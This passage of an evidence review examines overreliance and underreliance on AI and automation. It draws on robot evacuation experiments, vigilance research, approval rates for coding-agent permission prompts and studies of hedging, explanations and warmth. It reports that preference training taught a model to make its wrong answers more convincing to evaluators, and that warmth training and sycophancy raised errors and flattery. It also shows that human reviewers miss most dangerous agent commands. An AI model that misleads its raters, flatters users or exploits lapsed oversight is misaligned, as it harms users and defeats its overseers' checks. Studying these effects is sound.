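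A film question or a logic puzzle gives people little reason to be careful. Researchers at the University of California, Merced used virtual reality to simulate a far more serious decision, according to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026). About 300 students followed a guide robot through a detailed virtual copy of the real laboratory. The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistake. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the participant's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass.

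A robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, and 59% did, passing a safe exit or hiding place on their way towards the danger. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that did not look human. When the robot shut down, every participant immediately fled to safety or hid.

Under the checking rule, these people had strong reasons not to follow the robot. They had seen it make mistakes, an error could have been fatal if the danger were real, and there was a safe place close by. They all escaped once the robot stopped, which suggests they took the scene seriously and could find safety. The gap between the two robots is also hard to explain as a reasonable estimate of risk, since looking human doesn't make a robot better at finding an exit.

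The researchers think that extreme stress narrows attention and strengthens people's instinct to rely on others, which becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. If so, many participants were not estimating the robot's chance of error. After a mock fire in 2016, the engineer Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute offered a different explanation, that people think robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. His explanation fits the Merced result less well, because the students had just watched the robot get lost.

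A simpler possible explanation is that some of the students thought following the robot was their task, because they had been following it since the experiment began. A comparison with a human guide who had made the same two mistakes would show how much of the effect is particular to robots. It would also help to know how people behave when they might really be hurt. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a virtual evacuation with a matching one in a physical building, and people chose between the robot's distant exit and nearer ones in much the same way in both. Virtual reality therefore seems a fair substitute for a staged evacuation, though it may be a poorer one for a real fire.

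### Evidence that people ignore good advice

Long before chatbots, psychologists worried about people rejecting algorithms that outperformed them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their application data. Participants saw earlier forecasts by a statistical model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or the human's. The model was more accurate than the humans. Yet people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

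Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This kind of underreliance is harmful because even the best forecaster will often be wrong in a task as uncertain as predicting a student's career. The choice between forecasters should depend on which one is wrong less often.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, seems at first to contradict this. In six experiments, they told some people that numerical advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their answers further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating something from a picture, predicting which songs would be popular or guessing how attracted one person would be to another. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's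 estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Appreciation is also relative, since someone can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give both too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, although moving halfway would be more accurate.

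Both papers tested numerical forecasts or estimates, not language models that generate fluent arguments for their answers. But newer work with language models has also found that people give good advice too little weight.

### Shared evidence and trust

The yes-or-no example assumed that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, but in practice they may rely on the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. If both learned an answer from the same mistaken textbook, for example, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

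The researchers, who include Asuman Ozdaglar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call the share of the AI's evidence that a person already has the *overlap*. They then describe the person with two parameters:

- *Correlation awareness* runs from 0 to 1. At 1, she sees the true overlap. At 0, she treats everything behind the AI's answer as new.
- *Trust* is a multiplier on the weight she gives to the AI's information. At 1, she applies no discount. Below 1, she discounts it, and above 1, she exaggerates it. (This makes it closer to reliance than to trust in the usual sense of an attitude.)

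Suppose a doctor counts a shadow on a scan as two points for a disease and the patient's history as three points against it. The total is one point against, so she correctly rules the disease out. An AI then finds the same shadow on the scan and reports two points for the disease. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, gets a total of one point for the disease and makes the wrong diagnosis. If a weaker AI had missed the shadow, she would have kept her correct diagnosis.

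Because of this double counting, a better AI can make a person's decisions worse. In the model, a more capable AI draws on more pieces of evidence. If the person already has nearly all of them, improving the AI mostly gives her more to count twice. Low trust protects against this. If the doctor gave the AI's report only a quarter of its full weight, she would add half a point and still rule the disease out. Someone who fully accounted for the overlap and weighted the AI correctly would never do worse with it, on average, than without it.

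However, the harm can be small. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, shares 90% of the AI's evidence, ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight. Under Kong and colleagues' formulas, improving the AI's accuracy from 50% to 65% lowers her accuracy to about 75%. Her accuracy returns to 76% once the AI alone reaches about 74%, and further improvement in the AI raises it.

The researchers then estimated the two parameters from ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, saw a model's response and answered again. They used 2,199 pairs of first and second answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The harmful combination requires a large overlap, but the overlap was only about 7% with GPT-4o and 13% with Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. Workers also didn't ignore the overlap entirely,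 though the researchers couldn't tell from the data how aware of it they were. The AI's advice raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%.

The workers' trust was 0.285, meaning they gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. Advice that should have made an undecided worker 97% sure would have made her only about 73% sure.

That error lowered the workers' accuracy fairly little. When they initially disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule chose between the two answers using each worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. It followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, but was only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With Llama, the same sort of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read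 and judge the model's reasoning, while the rule couldn't.

The estimate of trust may also be too harsh on the workers. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response and couldn't tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Some of what looks like undertrust may therefore be reasonable caution.

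### When people rely too much and when too little

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in the AI systems, since people followed good and bad advice at fairly similar rates. Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers once they had opened the chat, and the ChatBench workers followed GPT-4o 70% of the time when the two disagreed. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some of Shaw and Nave's participants would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. But people who accept the AI's answer about three times in four will appear to rely on it too much if a researcher plants the errors, and too little if the AI is nearly always right.

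Overreliance is therefore most likely when an AI is less reliable on a task than people's experience has led them to expect, and when its mistakes are hard to spot. People are likely to over-rely on an AI that is good at most tasks and bad at a few, because their ordinary experience with it gives them no reason to expect the failures. Overreliance also seems to increase with fear, judging from the Merced experiment, and should increase when someone else bears the consequences of a mistake. Personal stakes and quick feedback reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it.

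People are most likely to underrely on an AI when it is much better than they are, and when they have seen it make mistakes without realizing that they would have made more themselves. Professionals may be especially prone to this, if the forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study are typical. Seeing mistakes did not have this effect on the Merced students, perhaps because frightened people have no time to hold a wrong turn against their guide.

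Whether people answer before seeing the AI's answer may matter too. The ChatBench workers answered first, as did the people judging hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues, who also made too little use of good advice. In the film and puzzle experiments, people could consult the AI before answering. These studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people can adopt someone else's answer more easily when they haven't yet given their own.

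## Why supervision weakens when an AI is usually right

People who supervise an AI learn how often it fails mainly by checking its work, and when failures are rare, almost every check finds no error. Suppose a user initially believes that an AI gets one answer in ten wrong, about as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten answers. After three checks that find no error, her estimate falls to one in 13, or 7.7%. In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above about 8%, so by her estimate she should now stop checking.

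That may be a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, each check has only a 6% chance of finding an error, so three checks in a row will find nothing about 83% of the time. She can't tell whether a check missed an error or there was none to find. Once she stops checking, she will notice only the failures that are too obvious to miss.

Two other terms in the calculation also change, while the loss from an uncaught error stays the same. The time spent checking becomes more valuable, because people with a reliable AI tend to take on other work they could be doing instead. The chance of catching an error falls, because people get out of practice at spotting failures they rarely see.

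### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its human operator more important while making the operator's job harder. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
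2. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But skill and knowledge fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for months may act like a beginner.
3. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.
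4. Watching is itself unreliable. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their eyes effectively on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people pay little attention to an alarm that has worked for a long time.
5. The organisation installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. The operator can't redo its decisions in time, so she can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, she has no sound basis for that either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

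She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Some of these points apply to AI better than others. The fifth step is most convincing when the only way to check a decision is to make it again. A programmer can often test code without following how the AI wrote it, although tests only catch the faults somebody thought to test for. Having to take over suddenly also matters less to someone who can stop an AI agent and come back to it later than to a pilot.

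Bainbridge did not think operators always rely too much on automation. At one plant she knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Her suggested remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes similar recommendations for people who use AI agents, such as regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task.

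### Experiments on vigilance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people detect malfunctions that an automated monitor misses. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, steering by hand and managing fuel while the monitor watched for malfunctions. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

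After about 20 minutes, people using the routine whose reliability was constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the main problem was competition for attention. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's fourth step, because half an hour in a laboratory, with failures common enough to measure, is a much easier test than a night shift in a control room.

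The constant group also included people whose routine was consistently poor. Complacency may therefore depend on how predictable a system is as well as how rarely it fails.

People can also check poorly when they have only one task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, draws on an earlier review which found that automation bias depends more on mental load than on doing several things at once. The harder it is to verify that a system is working, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

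In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, people who had an automated aid were also less vigilant. They missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3% of those events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

The group with the aid still had the higher total score. Skitka found that on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, people with it averaged 83 correct responses and people without it averaged 72. On the other 12, where the aid was silent or wrong, people with it averaged between five and six, and people without it nearly 12. Having the aid therefore meant about 11 more correct responses on the first set and about six fewer on the second, so it would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8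 times as much as a mistake on one of the other 88.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of making people more careful. Some participants worked with a partner who helped to monitor the gauges. Others learned in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching people about both errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed. People who have been warned can check an instruction when they receive one, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid hasn't reported.

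Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with AI agents, people were better at detecting a hidden defect in an agent's work if the agent had just failed visibly. The advantage shrank when even one correct interaction came in between. This suggests that caution wears off quickly, even when people have learned that an agent can fail.

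### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent can give its user a monitoring job much like the ones in these experiments. Before the agent runs a command, the user approves or refuses it in a permission prompt. A long session may contain hundreds of these prompts, nearly all for harmless commands, and the user is usually working on something else.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. To find out whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

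Suppose that 10,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. At the testers' overall rate, reviewers would stop one or two of them. Reading every prompt for five seconds would take almost 14 hours, or about 83 minutes for each dangerous command. Few people would keep that up, and it is not clear that they should.

The 97% figure is much weaker evidence than the experiment. A perfect reviewer who refused only the ten dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of the prompts, so excellent and very poor reviewers can both have high approval rates.

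The experiment also has weaknesses. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a real database to protect. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help distinguish detection from general caution. The company also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check by default, so it had a reason to want human review to look poor.

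The decline from 17% to 5% fits the older experiments on vigilance, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by clicking faster. Even when the command came early, before testers had much time to tire, more than four in five approved it, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. The prompts themselves and habits from previous work with agents may explain some of the rest.

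### What people are asked to review

Permission prompts often don't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In terms of the checking rule, even a careful reading of such a prompt has little chance of finding an error.

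People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agents that take actions beyond what their task requires. When participants had to approve each action, they allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions and refused the other 60%, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different actions and people. But each participant in this experiment saw seven overreaching actions, not one, and the theory predicts that people will catch more failures when failures are common.

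Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts for individual commands. This shows that the same people will push back when they have something to judge. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language, and concern what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch, since someone may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

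Asking people to review fewer, more important things might therefore restore some of their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft has argued for sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to human reviewers. But something must first decide which actions those are, and if it wrongly classes a dangerous action as routine, no reviewer will see it. Bainbridge raised the same problem about who notices when an alarm fails.

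Frequent approval is not good evidence of trust. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful as they got used to their agents. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes skipped review entirely when they were in a hurry. A developer with a deadline may approve a command that she doesn't trust.

### From approving each step to stepping in

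People can stop approving individual actions and still supervise an agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

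Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals would exaggerate how much supervision has weakened.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors, however. Anthropic found that the most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more intervention however closely they were watching.

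The users being compared were probably also different kinds of people. The data on automatic approval covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Part of the trend may reflect who becomes a heavy user, rather than how a typical person changes with practice. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because users can test it before releasing it. A lawyer can't test a contract drafted by an agent by running it.

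### Code review under a flood of code

Weaker review does not always lead to visible harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced a goal of doubling their output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. Ten months after the announcement, the number of merged pull requests per developer had roughly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

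Human review did not keep up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it would be expected to rise if many more bad changes were getting through. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

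This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the lost human review was unnecessary. Automated review had replaced much of it, so the company never tested what would happen with less review overall. He and his colleagues also caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Somebody has to notice a bad change before anyone can reverse it, and a fault that surfaces two years later would not appear in data that end in April 2026.

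The data also show little sign of complacency about AI in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers were short of time for all pull requests, because the total number had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

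Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human review comments per line fell. They argue that there could be too much AI output for people to oversee long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. A company could ease that problem by adding reviewers or slowing the flow of code, but neither would do much for Bainbridge's operator, who has too little to look at.

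## How a model's way of answering changes how much people rely on it

People who don't check an AI's answer may judge it by how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it lists sources and how friendly it is. These cues help them only if they differ between right and wrong answers. A feature that makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance.

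### Hedges

How confident an answer sounds strongly affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every percentage in the paper's list is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

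The effect was much smaller in a larger experiment. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. They added hedges to a random half of the answers for some participants. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

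| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Correct final answers | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

Of the two groups that saw hedged AI answers, only the one that saw first-person hedges differed by a statistically significant amount from the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

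The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere for information. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers.

First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful about answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong, participants who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33% of the time. Participants in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time when the AI's wrong answer had no hedge, and 52% when it had one. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain.

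First-person hedges also reduced participants' desire to use the system, from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but barely changed how trustworthy they believed it was. A company that measures success by how often people come back would have a reason to leave the hedges out.

Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, cites the experiment in its design guidance, which suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" and "I am 60% confident that". The experiment supports the first kind of phrase but did not test percentages. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their own users.

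### Confidence and length

A developer who wants hedges to be informative needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. The estimate can come from the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

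The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the readers' estimates by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The models' probabilities did it 75% to 78% of the time, and the readers' estimates only 59% to 60%. The models' ordinary explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

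Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a general problem, because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Readers who expected the models' usual performance would overestimate their accuracy on these questions. Readers' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way.

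A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure", and more confident when explanations were longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses.

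A detailed explanation is a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is correct, because the model can produce a hundred fluent words in support of either a right or a wrong answer. A person reasonably gets some credit for a detailed explanation, since most people would struggle to explain at length why something false is true.

To simulate a model whose wording matched its probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the two agreed, such as an "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. In these cases, people were better at judging which answers were likely to be right.

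However, their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which may explain why hedges improved their accuracy. In terms of the checking rule, a hedge can correct someone's estimate of the chance of error, but this is useful only if they can find the error or decline to answer.

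### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give some supporting detail with an answer, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the two separately and together. Each of 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often their final answer matched the model's:

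| | Answer alone | With an explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **Model wrong** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

In the first column, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The researchers produced explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it wrote a plausible paragraph. In this experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by about five, so people's average accuracy rose from about 45% to 48%. If the model were wrong more often, explanations could lower accuracy.

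Sources alone did better, raising average accuracy to about 53%. They increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation undid most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68% back up to 77%.

Sources mainly help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, even though the links were real and generally accurate.

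Links can also make an answer more believable simply by being there, according to some participants. When the model's answer was wrong, adding sources still raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Inaccurate or irrelevant links might therefore increase overreliance. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI search engines often supplied inaccurate sources.

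Careful readers can sometimes catch a mistake from the explanation alone. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with the wrong answers in these three cases 70% of the time, which is a high rate, though lower than the 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

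### Clarifying questions

AI assistants increasingly ask a question or two before they answer, which can improve the answer because people often leave out what they want. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these questions also make people less careful.

Researchers gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that two of the three each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock that suited her preference but took two weeks to arrive.

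| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones. People who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. Their general trust in it did not change, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the rise in acceptance.

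Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while the other group received a random option, so people who were asked questions had less reason to request changes. Zheng and colleagues studied the questions and the personalised answers together, so they can't separate the two effects.

A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence that people checked less carefully. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was in the part that no question had covered. They also pointed out the mistake less often when a question had covered that part (23% against 37%). People may have assumed that the assistant had dealt properly with any topic it asked about, when it had handled their stated preference correctly but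 missed a requirement in the same part of the decision.

People's accounts of their habits were a poor guide to this. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

### Warmth

A friendly tone could increase overreliance by making people accept more of a model's wrong answers, or by making the model give more wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for the second effect.

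In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations. They then compared the original and warmer models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

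The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap between warm and original models grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

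The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one test. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. The training had therefore not simply damaged the models. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradiction.

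Simply instructing a model to be warm can have a similar effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that when users stated false beliefs, this instruction raised error rates by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training.

These accuracy tests involved no users, so they show how warmth changes a model's answers but not how people respond to them. Another experiment, part of a study of sycophancy, gave 804 people a reply about a personal conflict in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict. If that result is typical, the main danger of a warm model is that it makes more mistakes.

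### Agreement

That experiment comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* examines a broader kind of sycophancy than agreeing with false factual claims, such as that London is the capital of France. A model can also flatter a user by approving of what she did, even when she has made no factual claim that anyone could check.

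They first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google approved of users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post selected, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

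Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model set either to support them or not to. Those given the supportive model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict.

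People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say that they would return to it. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but it affected their judgement just as much. Lower trust also did not reduce reliance in Skitka's flight task.

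The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic rather than supportive ones making them less apologetic. Nobody knew who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and some of those people may have been right to maintain their position. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of overreliance, because Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

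### How training can reward these features

In preference training, a rater who can't tell that a confident answer is wrong may prefer it to a hesitant answer that is right. A rater who does this is over-relying on the wrong answer, and the training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for a total of 66 approvals. Training could increase that total by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more convincing. If the model still gets 60 right but raters now approve 60% of the wrong answers, the total rises to 78. A developer who measures approval would see an improvement, but the model is no more accurate, and raters approve twice as many wrong answers as before.

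*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested for this pattern. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. The researchers compared a model before and after this training on reading questions and programming problems whose answers they could check independently. They recruited skilled evaluators from universities and a freelancing site to judge the model's answers. On problems that both versions got wrong, evaluators approved the wrong answers more often after the training, though nobody had set out to train the model to mislead them.

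The link between preference training and the other features is less direct. Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. In their ratings, people preferred the supportive replies, which shows that the incentive exists, but the researchers did not train any models to test its effect.

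Raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the warmth study learned only by imitating rewritten conversations and still became less accurate. A developer could therefore make a model less accurate just by training it on friendly examples, without asking anyone which answers they preferred.

### When a model should hedge

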